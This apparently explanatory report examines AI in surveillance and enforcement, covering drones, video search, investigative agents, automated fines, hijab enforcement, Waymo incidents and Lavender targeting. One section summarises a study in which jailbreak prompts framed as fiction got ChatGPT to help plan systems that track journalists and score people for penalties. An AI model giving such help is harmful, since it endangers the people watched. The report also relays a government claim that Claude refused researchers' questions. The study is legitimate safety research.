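Even under human control, the drones followed people who had apparently done nothing wrong, some of them for 10 to 15 minutes. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, watched the footage for Wired. In one video, a drone followed two men driving around the city and zoomed in through their open sunroof until the passenger's phone screen was visible. The men then parked, took a basketball out of the trunk and went to play. Police had logged the reason for the flight as a suspicious person in a vehicle. Stanley admits that he, too, had started to find their driving suspicious, although they were probably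 just looking for parking.

Following the same car on the ground would have taken officers and vehicles, and the men might have noticed. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* argues that automatic following lets police monitor more people because it needs less labour. The San Francisco footage supports this concern. When following someone takes so little work, an officer has less reason to stop if the first few minutes show no sign of a crime.

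Many of the flights seemed to Stanley to accomplish nothing. Some drones wandered around an area, while others hovered where officers had already arrived. He acknowledges that finding nothing can be useful if it saves officers a trip. The logs do not show how often that happens, and the stated purpose of one "Criminal Investigation" flight was to check on someone's well-being. Two days of daytime video, some of it from training flights, is also too little to establish a success rate. The police could calculate one by recording whether each flight changed what officers did next.

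Records from other cities also show that much of the work is routine. New Orleans police sent piloted drones overwhelmingly to minor incidents in 2025, according to The Appeal. Police in Chula Vista, California, made nearly 20,000 drone flights in six years. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* cites a Wired analysis that found an average flight passed over blocks with about 4,700 residents. The camera would have recorded only some of those residents, and hardly any of the 4,700 had anything to do with the call.

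### Border Patrol's request for automatic launches

When a tower on the US border with Mexico raises an alert, people usually decide whether to send a drone. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Border Patrol* describes a tower in Arizona that detects movement and notifies a dispatch centre. The centre tells agents on the ground, who launch a drone for a closer look.

On 6 November 2026, the Border Patrol published a request for information about docked drones that could launch within five minutes of an alert from a tower or other sensor, with a goal of three minutes (Rahman, 2026, *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*). The drones could track several people or vehicles at once, by day or night, and work out their positions before alerting agents. They could then return to their docks by themselves.

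CBP is researching the market for drone dock systems for the Border Patrol and has not decided to buy any. It may invite companies to demonstrate their drones at their own expense, including how well the drones fly autonomously and what they do if they lose their radio link, according to ExecutiveGov's *CBP Seeks Drone Dock Systems for Border Patrol* (2026).

Rahman does not say whether a person would approve each launch. Without that approval, a tower's software could classify a distant shape as a person, and a drone could fly toward it before anyone had looked at the picture. The launch would then be at level 10 on the ten-level scale, although agents would still decide whether to arrest anyone. The requested speed does not require this, because five minutes is enough time for an agent to look at a picture and press a button. Skydio already markets a compromise to border agencies, in which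 an alert starts the flight and a person watches the video and can take control.

Automatic drone launches could correct some of the towers' mistakes, because a drone overhead can tell cattle from people more easily than a camera two miles away. The Border Patrol could then set the towers to report more doubtful shapes, and send drones to check them before alerting an agent. This might find people whom the towers now classify as animals, but it would not help anyone the towers still failed to report.

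The number of drones would limit how many alerts they could check. A drone making one flight an hour can check about ten alerts in a ten-hour night, and if cattle cause the first alert, it may be recharging when a person causes the second. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 420 metres in five minutes, so the tower has to keep tracking them or the drone has to search when it arrives. Drones can also be unreliable. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that technical failures, maintenance problems and an ageing fleet had limited the Border Patrol's existing small drones, according to Defense Daily's *Small Drones Improve Border Patrol's Operations But Limitations Exist, DHS IG Says*.

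### Driverless patrol cars in China

Police in several Chinese cities reportedly use patrol cars with no officers on board. IBTimes UK's *China's AI Police Cars Use Facial Recognition in a 24/7 Surveillance Shift* describes cars that drive around the clock, compare faces with a watchlist, and look for false number plates, illegal parking and dangerous driving. The cars send alerts to command centres, where officers decide what to do.

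The article is weak evidence because it names no city, police force or manufacturer, and it quotes social media posts but no official document. It also leaves open whether someone supervises the driving remotely, as the pilot of a police drone does, so how much the cars do alone is unconfirmed.

If the description is accurate, the cars automate the same surveillance steps as London's facial recognition vans, but have no officers nearby to check an alert in person. The command centre would have to send someone, and the flagged person might be gone by then unless the car followed them. The article does not mention that the cars can do this.

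## AI models that interpret video and run investigations

The patrol cars reported in China look for a fixed list of things, such as false number plates and illegal parking. Most surveillance software works this way, and adding to the list takes work. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a system that recognizes vandalism. To build it, Dumitru and Spînu had to assemble 614 clips of vandalism, check them by hand and train a network on them. The network sorted clips into normal behaviour, fights and vandalism with 94 per cent accuracy, but it has no category for other acts, such as climbing a fence.

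Newer systems can detect things beyond a fixed list. Some learn what is usual at a place and flag anything else, while others look for whatever a user describes in ordinary words. Language models can also plan an investigation and run the searches themselves, although the police products in use so far seem to do only parts of this.

### Flagging what is rare

In video anomaly detection, developers train a model on ordinary footage, and the software then flags whatever differs from it. One common method trains a network to predict the next frame of video from the frames before it. The software measures how far the real frame differs from the prediction and sends an alert if the difference exceeds a threshold. For example, after training on weeks of footage from a railway platform, the network predicts a commuter's walk well but a cyclist's ride badly, so the software can flag the cyclist without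 having been trained to recognize bicycles.

In an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs, the historian of science Anna Gielas describes a crowd moving towards the platform edge at 7:35 in the morning as the usual commute, and one person drifting towards it at noon, when mainly freight trains pass, as an anomaly. The person may be in danger or may have misread the timetable, but the software detects only that such scenes were rare in its training footage.

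If 10,000 people use the platform each day and the operator sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 1 per cent, the system will send about 100 alerts a day, even on days when nobody does anything wrong. If one of the 10,000 is a thief, at most one of those alerts will be about the thief, and there may well be none, because pickpockets try to look like everyone else. A wheelchair user might set off an alert every morning if few wheelchairs appeared in the training footage. If drug dealing was common in that footage, the model will classify it as normal.

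Flagging rare events works better in places where almost nobody should be, such as a railway tunnel or a locked warehouse at 3 a.m., because most unusual events there are worth checking.

Companies already sell anomaly detection. Dumitru and Spînu list unusual-behaviour detection among the features of cameras from Verkada, an American company. Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* that researchers whose work underlies such products mostly chose the events in their tests without asking police or security staff which ones mattered. The researchers also used footage from fixed cameras, and models trained on it perform poorly on shaky video from a moving robot.

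Some false alarms about behaviour come from systems other than anomaly detection. Gielas recounts how police drew their guns on Taki Allen, a teenager eating crisps outside his Baltimore school in October 2025, after software mistook the snack for a gun. The error seems to have come from a weapon detector, which searches for one kind of object.

### Searching video in words

Developers train vision-language models on pictures paired with text so that the models can relate pictures to descriptions. To search stored video, software converts each clip and an officer's typed query into lists of numbers, then ranks the clips by how closely their lists match the query's, much as face recognition compares templates. Other models take video frames and a question and write an answer. An operator can give such a model a standing instruction, such as "alert me if anyone climbs the north fence", which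 the software repeats to the model every few seconds.

Police and intelligence services already use tools that search video by description, such as Flock's FreeForm, which finds people from a typed phrase. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report on tools that can find two men handing over a bag, a recently repainted car, or a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. A European official whose country uses the technology in its cities called it "the holy grail of surveillance", which is strong evidence of demand but not of accuracy. The search for changed clothes is probably the least reliable of the three, because the software must first link sightings of the same person, a step prone to error.

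Zhou and colleagues ran one of the few tests designed with the people who would use such a system. They listed 38 relevant events, drawn from 13,234 campus crime records and ten research datasets, with advice from five serving police officers. Then they had 22 actors perform such events in front of a patrol robot and recorded ten daytime and ten nighttime videos, each 22 to 30 minutes long. Their prototype gives a general video model carefully written instructions and shows the results to an operator.

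The prototype's *F1 score* was 15 per cent better than that of Google's Gemini 2.0 overall, 6 per cent better by day and 23 per cent better by night. It also did much better than HolmesVAD, a model built for anomaly detection. Like the tracking score IDF1, F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number. A system that finds 10 of 12 real events but raises 10 false alarms has an F1 of 62.5 per cent, the same as a system that finds only half the events but is correct in 83 per cent of its reports. A police force therefore can't tell from a higher F1 whether it will get fewer false alarms. Gemini 2.0 is now an old model, and a newer one might match the prototype without special instructions.

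Nine professionals who tried the prototype said that it reduced manual work and that its written explanations made them more confident, but they worried about false alarms and privacy. The worry about false alarms is reasonable, because the test used less than ten hours of staged video, which is too little to show how many false alarms a control room would get in a week. The explanations could also make users too confident, because a model can fluently describe something that did not happen.

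### Agents that link searches together

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as video search, a number-plate database and a web browser. Given a goal, the model writes the first search, other software runs it, and the model uses the results to choose the next one. This continues until the model produces an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

Suppose someone breaks a shop window during a protest and a detective asks an AI agent who did it. The agent searches the street cameras and finds a man in a red jacket holding a hammer. It follows him to a parked car, looks up the plate, and finds a photograph of the owner in a red jacket among the owner's social-media posts. It then gives the detective the owner's name and a report, with no human input beyond the detective's one-sentence request.

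The report may look stronger than it is. The man with the hammer might have borrowed the car, or the agent might have followed a different person in a red jacket to it. The photograph adds less support than it seems to, because red jackets are common and the agent looked at the owner's posts only because of the plate. To check the result, the detective would have to examine each link separately, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

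In The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson says he expects police to put all their data into a model and ask for the most likely suspect, then "work backwards to see if it's accurate". His concern is sound because such a model, like re-identification software that has to rank every candidate, would produce a suspect even if the culprit appeared in none of the records.

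The article treats this "agentic policing" as a future possibility. The products it describes each do one part of the work, such as searching body-camera footage or suggesting a suspect by facial recognition. More than 300 public safety agencies use software from Mark43, which sells one tool that drafts police reports and another that summarizes case files. The company says that dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating these two tools, and that humans keep control. Arkansas is building a platform to connect data from police agencies across the state. An agent would need this kind of access to link records by itself.

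*Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that takes instructions in ordinary language and tracks vehicles, ships and aircraft in satellite video. A satellite typically observes a place for only 20 to 30 seconds, and a language model can take several seconds over each decision. A small program prepared in advance therefore makes routine choices, such as how strictly to link sightings, 2.5 seconds into each observation. The language model interprets the mission and handles exceptions. Across four missions, the system carried out its instructions with an accuracy of up to 0.99. It cannot identify anyone because each target is only a few pixels wide.

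City cameras have the same speed problem on a larger scale. An agent there would be more likely to direct fast detectors and searches than to watch the video itself.

### ChatGPT's answers to surveillance requests

Language models can also help people build surveillance systems. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations. OpenAI attributed the accounts to China. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested how readily the chatbot gives such help.

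The test used 110 prompts in seven categories, including camera networks, profiling individuals and writing surveillance code. Half were plain requests, and half were *jailbreak* prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting the request as fiction. Each prompt went to the free public version of ChatGPT in a new logged-out session between March and May 2026. One person read every reply and judged whether it gave substantive help.

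Fifteen of the prompts were requests to plan autonomous surveillance through automated workflows that collect data, score people, send alerts and trigger consequences with little human review.

| Prompts | Substantive help, all categories | Substantive help, autonomous planning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33 of 55 (60.0%) | 2 of 7 (28.6%) |
| Jailbreak | 40 of 55 (72.7%) | 6 of 8 (75.0%) |
| All | 73 of 110 (66.4%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |

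One reader judged eight of the fifteen replies, or 53.3 per cent, to be substantive help with planning such a system. This figure doesn't measure how autonomous surveillance has become, or whether any of the planned systems would work. It also doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with such requests in general, and Hussain says the prompts were not designed to show that. The figure depends on the mixture of prompts. With only the direct ones, it would have been 28.6 per cent, the lowest rate for direct prompts in any category. Even if the fifteen had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 79 per cent.

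Some of the replies were still disturbing. One described a system that would follow journalists and activists on social media, compare their posts with a database of known associates and recommend action against each person every day. Another described software that would restrict travel or suspend financial services once someone's score crossed a threshold. Two other AI models judged the same replies and agreed with the human reader on 84.5 to 95.5 per cent of them. This suggests the coding was fairly consistent, although one of those models had also helped to write the prompts.

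It is less clear how much difference ChatGPT's help makes, because the study did not compare it with an ordinary web search. Hussain accepts that much of the information is probably already available in manuals and forums, but argues that ChatGPT adds value by combining it and answering follow-up questions. That might help a small police force or a stalker more than a skilled engineer, who would gain little.

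### Whether AI removes the cost of watching people

Gielas argues that watching a population used to require informants, police to follow suspects and clerks to read files. Unlike software, these people needed sleep and might have second thoughts about a command. If she is right, the cost of labour no longer limits how many people a government can watch.

The running costs support her argument. *City Sentinel* (Shabir, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with six detectors, for faces, number plates, fire, weapons, violence and road accidents. One workstation with an ordinary gaming graphics card could process four live cameras. If the workstation costs $1,500, lasts three years and draws 400 watts, and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the total is about 70 cents per camera per day. An operator paid $25 an hour to watch 25 screens costs $24 per camera per day, over thirty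 times as much.

But false alerts can use up the saving. City Sentinel's face recognition had a false-positive rate of 2.1 per cent in good light. If that means 2.1 per cent of passing faces, a camera that sees 5,000 faces a day would raise 105 false alerts. At one minute each, checking them would cost about $44 a day, more than the operator the software replaced. London's 2026 log recorded one false alert for every 270,000 faces. At that rate, the same camera would raise one about every 54 days, and checking would cost almost nothing. The software therefore saves labour costs with the best face recognition, but not with a cheap system whose hardware costs the same.

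Judging behaviour is harder than matching faces. City Sentinel's violence detector classified 82.1 per cent of video frames correctly. If it classified one frame a second and had the same error rate in the street, it would make about 15,000 errors a day on each camera, too many for any control room to check.

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a detection to persist across consecutive frames. Dumitru and Spînu combined this rule with other filters in a fire and smoke detector, and cut the false-alarm rate in their tests from 52 to 4 per cent. If a detector wrongly fired on one frame in ten at random, it would do so on five frames in a row only once in 100,000 times. Real errors are less random, because steam that looks like smoke in one frame usually looks like smoke in the next, so requiring persistence helps less than this calculation suggests.

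Vision-language models and agents also cost more to run than simple detectors. City Sentinel's object detector takes 12 milliseconds per frame. A language model that took two seconds to answer a question about the same frame would need about 170 times as long, probably on more expensive hardware. Running it on every frame from every camera in a city would be very expensive, so an operator would do better to let a simple detector choose the frames, although anything the detector missed would then never reach the language model.

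The labour argument is strongest for searches of stored footage. An officer runs one search instead of having the footage analysed continuously, and can stop after checking the first few results. Police can therefore cheaply look into someone's past movements after taking an interest in them, even if watching everyone live remains expensive.

Even when analysis is cheap, people still have to act on it. Gielas's conclusion that dictatorship "increasingly requires only a purchase order" goes too far, because although the software in Xinjiang flagged more than 24,000 people in a week, officials had to carry out the detentions. New technology can also add work. According to Zhou and colleagues, the New York police retired a patrol robot after two months of use because it achieved little and was a burden to operate.

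### Limits that AI developers set

Developers can also limit how their software is used by training it to refuse certain commands or by writing restrictions into contracts. According to Hussain, OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, rules out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting. OpenAI relies on contract terms and on running the models in the cloud, where it keeps some control over them. Such limits don't bind anyone who uses software that runs on their own computer, as most of City Sentinel's does.

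Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give up similar limits. Its chief executive said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, that the Department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It supported lawful foreign intelligence work and had already supplied Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

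Amodei makes a version of the labour argument against domestic surveillance. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. If so, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not prevent it.

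The Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, which barred its products from Department contracts. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, defended the designation on CNBC on 20 November, in remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms prohibit using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. The Department's suppliers include weapons developers, and if they cannot use the software for their work, he said, "they're a risk to our supply chain".

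The restrictions Michael described are much broader than Amodei's two exceptions, and Michael did not address domestic surveillance in those remarks. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The government disputed this in the appeals court, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It cited Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate the company's terms, and Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Department feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

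Amodei and the Department also disagree about who should set the limits. Amodei accepts that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He claims only the right to withhold a product from two uses. For the Department, a supplier that keeps this right may withhold something the Department has come to depend on. That is a real problem in combat, but a weaker reason to demand help with domestic surveillance, where a delay is less likely to cost lives.

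Federal courts have split over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. On 27 August a judge in California ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The statute in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Neither ruling settles whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

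A spokesperson has since confirmed that the Department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because the court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

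## Cases where a machine's finding leads to a penalty or an attack

Most of the systems described so far leave the decision about a person to a guard, an agent or an officer. In a few, officials make that decision in seconds or not at all. Traffic cameras can send out fines that no official has seen. Israeli intelligence officers have described taking about 20 seconds to approve each bombing target chosen by software.

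### Traffic fines with and without a reviewer

A fine for average speed is easy to automate. One camera photographs a car's number plate, and a second photographs it again three kilometres later. If 90 seconds have passed, the car averaged 120 kilometres an hour. Software compares that with the limit, looks up the registered owner and prints a letter. Nobody has to interpret a picture, because the offence depends on a calculated speed. In their 2018 guidance on automated decisions, European data protection authorities gave speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example.

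The software can still identify the wrong car. In 2021 a council in Bath, in the west of England, sent a driver in Surrey a penalty for using a bus lane. The camera's software had read the word KNITTER on a pedestrian's T-shirt as the driver's number plate, KN19 TER. Either nobody at the council looked at the picture before the letter went out, or somebody looked too quickly to notice that it showed a woman on foot rather than the driver's car.

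Detecting drivers who are holding phones is harder, because the software has to classify what is in a driver's hand. In New South Wales, Australia, which introduced cameras for this in 2019, a person checks each image the software flags before the state issues a fine. In a six-month pilot, the cameras checked 8.5 million vehicles and found more than 100,000 drivers using phones. At ten seconds an image, people would have needed about 23,600 hours to check every vehicle, or about 560 hours to check only the flagged images if there were 200,000 of them.

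To illustrate what the reviewer adds, suppose a million drivers pass a camera and 10,000 of them are holding phones. The software flags 90 per cent of the drivers holding phones and 0.1 per cent of the others. A reviewer then spends ten seconds on each flagged image and rejects 90 per cent of the mistaken flags, but also 2 per cent of the correct ones.

| System | Correct fines | Wrong fines | Share of fines that are wrong | Review time |
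|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines go out automatically | 9,000 | 990 | 9.9% | None |
| A person confirms each image | 8,820 | 99 | 1.1% | 28 hours |

Spending twenty-eight hours to spare 891 people a wrong fine seems worthwhile, but the reviewer sees only one still picture, which can be misleading. Tim Hansen, a Dutch IT worker, received a €380 fine in 2023 for using a phone while driving. He said he had been scratching his head. Dutch police also have a person check these images, so the reviewer had apparently made the same mistake as the software. A hand held beside an ear looks much the same with or without a phone in it, so another photograph taken a moment later would have helped more than an additional reviewer.

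Reviewing only the fines that people dispute takes less work than reviewing them all. Business Today, writing about AI cameras on Indian highways, notes that a flagged incident doesn't prove a violation, and calls for human review when someone contests a decision. If a third of the 990 wrongly fined drivers in the example appealed, and every appeal succeeded, 660 would still pay for something they had not done. The official who hears the appeal is the last person who can stop a fine, but can do so only for drivers with the time and confidence to object.

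In the same article, a founder of Vehant Technologies, which sells video analysis, says he wants highway systems to move from detecting incidents to "enabling instant action". That makes sense for a crash or a stalled car, where a minute's delay could cause another collision. The need for speed doesn't justify automating fines, because a person can review the photograph later.

Some automatic penalties take effect before anyone can appeal. In November 2018, a camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo detected the face of Dong Mingzhu, a well-known businesswoman, in an advertisement on a passing bus. The system displayed her picture on a public screen and labeled her a jaywalker. The police later removed the picture and said they would improve the software, but the penalty was public shaming, which had already happened.

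### Moscow's quarantine app

In spring 2020, Moscow used automatic fines to keep people with Covid-19 at home. Patients outside hospital, including some with only suspected infections, had to install an app called Social Monitoring. It tracked the phone's location and requested selfies at unpredictable times to check that the patient was still with the phone. Missing a request brought a fine of 4,000 roubles, then about $55. By late May the city had issued about 54,000 fines, and the app had a little over 60,000 registered users.

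Human Rights Watch reported that month that the app had wrongly fined people who never left home. Some were fined after technical faults, and others after requests that arrived while they were asleep. One fine went to a bedridden professor.

Part of the problem was that the app did not detect the offence itself. It detected a missing selfie, which could mean that the patient had gone out, or that they were asleep or had a flat battery. Repeated requests made such accidents likely to end in a fine. If the app asked for three selfies a day for 14 days, and one request in a hundred failed for an innocent reason, the chance of at least one wrongful fine would be

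1 − 0.99⁴² ≈ 34 per cent.

No official had to consider the case before the fine was issued. The last person who could cancel it was whoever handled the appeal, and the record they saw would show only that no selfie had arrived. Phoning patients first would have settled many cases, but it would have required the labour that the app was meant to save.

### Iran's enforcement of compulsory hijab

Iranian police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to find women who appeared in public without a hijab. In July, Amnesty International reported, citing police figures, that about a million women had received text messages warning that they could lose their cars. The police had sent another 133,174 messages ordering people not to use their vehicles for a set period, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. They had sent about 500 warnings for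 every car they confiscated. A text costs almost nothing to send, so the police could pressure far more women than their officers could stop.

In March 2025 the UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran reported that police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report an unveiled woman in a vehicle by entering the number plate, place and time. The app flagged the vehicle to the police and texted the registered owner in real time, warning that the police could impound the car if the violation continued. By September 2024 the app also covered women in ambulances, taxis and public transport.

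With Nazer, a person sees a woman and decides that she has broken the law, and software then sends the warning, the reverse of the order at a border tower. If nobody checks the report, the person who made it is the last one able to stop the text message, and may have seen the woman for a second through a car window. The message goes to the car's owner, who may have been at home while someone else drove. A police officer could later refuse to impound the car, but would be acting on a flag against its number plate and might never have seen the woman.

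The mission also reported that authorities had used drones to monitor hijab compliance in Tehran and southern Iran, and had installed facial recognition at the entrance to Tehran's Amirkabir University. Facial recognition can identify the woman herself, while the number-plate system identifies only the owner of a car. Facial recognition also extends enforcement to women on foot.

Since then, enforcement has depended heavily on politics. The government had suspended a harsher hijab law in December 2024, shortly before it was due to take effect, but the older laws remained. In spring 2025, women in Isfahan said they had received text warnings after walking in the street, and in some cases their relatives received them too. By late 2025, many women in Tehran were going out unveiled, and enforcement varied widely from place to place. The authorities still had the cameras and the app, so they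 could tighten enforcement again without building anything new.

### A toy gun in a driverless taxi

On 6 July 2026, two 15-year-old boys in San Mateo, California, were drinking alcohol in a driverless Waymo taxi and firing a toy gun that shoots Orbeez, small water-filled beads, out of the window. Waymo called the police. Its representative told the boys that the car had stopped working, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo* (2026). A video described in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo reports teen riders for bad behavior* (2026) shows at least five officers with a police dog then approaching with their weapons raised.

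Evidence shows that a person watched the video before Waymo called the police on its teenage riders. The police said that Waymo's systems "detected behavior" that triggered a safety response, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), which could suggest that software detected a gun and summoned officers by itself. But the police spokesperson, Jeanine Luna, told FOX 11 Los Angeles that Waymo's staff had described a black firearm going up and down, passing between the boys and being hidden from passers-by, and then a recoil, so somebody had evidently watched for long enough to follow what was happening. InsideEVs also reports that Waymo's operations team phoned 911 after seeing the passengers shooting out of the car.

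It is less clear what made the staff look. The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) attributes the discovery to remote monitors in one paragraph, but in another it describes the cameras as having "flagged" what looked like a real firearm. Waymo did not answer NPR's questions about the incident. Software may have sent an alert that an employee then checked, or an employee may have opened the video for another reason, such as the drinking. In either case, a human was in the loop before the call to the police, and the report to them was still wrong about the gun.

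The employee was the last person who could have prevented the armed response. The camera inside the car showed a black object that recoiled, but the employee may have had no sound. Waymo's privacy policy states that it records audio only during calls with its support staff or when a rider turns on the microphones. Asking the boys about the gun might have revealed that it was a toy, but it could also have provoked someone with a real one. Calling the police was therefore reasonable, even though it turned out to be a mistake.

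The call passed the mistake on to the officers. Luna said they made a high-risk stop because they had received a report that people who might be intoxicated were shooting a "firearm" from a moving vehicle. The officers who pointed their weapons at the car were the last people who could have kept the boys from being hurt. They could see two people in a parked car and had been told that one had a gun. They did not shoot, found the toy and released the boys to their parents without arresting them, though charges remained possible.

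Security expert Bruce Schneier compared Waymo's cameras to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. The comparison is fair regarding the company's interest in its property, but a taxi driver also hears the passengers and can usually tell beads from bullets, while the Waymo employee had only the video.

A later incident shows why Waymo might accept some false alerts. Shortly before 4 a.m. on 3 September, the company stopped a car in San Francisco after detecting a violation of its terms "involving a firearm", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). Police found a loaded assault-style rifle and arrested two juveniles. Waymo did not say in its statement whether software or an employee noticed the gun first. Two cases, one involving a toy and the other a real rifle, are far too few to estimate an error rate, and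 Waymo has not published its own figure.

The cameras can also miss a gun. On 17 November, a passenger in San Francisco got into a Waymo taxi and found a loaded handgun on the back seat. *Waymo Passenger Finds Loaded Handgun Riding Shotgun In Autonomous Taxi* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the passenger told Waymo, and that a Waymo specialist spoke to him before calling 911. The specialist told the 911 operator that the man was a firearms instructor who had found the gun in the car and unloaded it. The police therefore knew that he had done nothing wrong, which they could not have learned from an alert that reported only a weapon in a taxi. Waymo later reviewed its trip data to identify which earlier rider had left the gun, so it evidently had not acted on the weapon before sending the car to its next passenger.

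Monitoring inside Waymo's cars will probably increase. In August 2026 California's regulator approved the company's updated safety plan. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) lists "in-vehicle detection and intervention" among the company's measures against children riding alone. The letter does not specify whether software or staff do the detecting, which would determine how often an employee has reason to open a live video.

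### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The gravest allegations concern the Israeli military's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers described one system, Lavender, that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and another, "Where's Daddy?", that alerted the military when suspects went home.

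According to the officers, Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those members. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise someone's score. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a target, which involved the same tradeoff as setting a face-matching threshold. Displaced civilians also change phones and addresses often, so the war could make innocent people look more suspicious.

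The officers said that, about two weeks into the war, the military approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. If the sample contained 300 names chosen at random, the true number could plausibly be between about 2,400 and 5,000. The number also depends on who counts as a militant, and some of the officers said the definition was loose.

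One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. If every one of the 37,000 names received the same treatment, the reviews would take

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours,

or about 26 eight-hour days for a single person. An hour on each name would take 37,000 hours, which about 230 people could complete in four working weeks. A large military could find that many people if it considered the work important enough. The short reviews therefore can't be explained by the length of the list alone, although investigating someone properly also requires evidence, and more staff would not necessarily have produced it.

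The content of the officers' check matters even more than its length. According to +972's sources, they mainly checked whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This would reveal a mistake if the software had marked a woman, but even a longer check of the target's sex would not reveal that the software had confused one man with another or marked a male civilian whose habits resembled a militant's.

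"Where's Daddy?" introduced more possible errors. A brother or son may have borrowed the phone used to track the target, or the target may leave between the alert and the strike. Sources told Abraham that the military sometimes bombed a house without checking again that the target was inside, and killed a family when he was not there. They also said that in the first weeks it allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. On this account, the intelligence officer who approved the name was the last person in a position to question whether the target was a militant. Those who carried out the strike could still have called it off, but they had a location and probably little of the evidence against the target.

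The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

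Parts of the military's denial are hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. In a public talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, a commander in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said the military had used it during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and that people still made the decisions. The talk establishes that Israel had a tool of the kind +972 described, but not how the military used Lavender after October 2023 or how carefully anyone checked the results.

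Later reporting supports other parts of the account. The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed. In August 2025 +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on an Israeli intelligence database that named 47,653 Palestinians as active members of the two groups' military wings. This makes the length of the list the officers described plausible, but the database does not show whether software or analysts added each name.

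The reports of 20-second reviews and a 10 per cent error rate come from six anonymous people with direct experience. Their testimony is substantial evidence, especially when they describe their own conduct unfavourably, but they may have seen only some units or the most hurried weeks. The military could test their account by releasing, if only to an independent body, how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name. A low rejection rate alone would not prove that reviewers were careless, since nine in ten names may have been correct. Much stronger evidence would be that they rejected almost none of the names that later turned out to be wrong.

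### Intelligence reports that no analyst has handled

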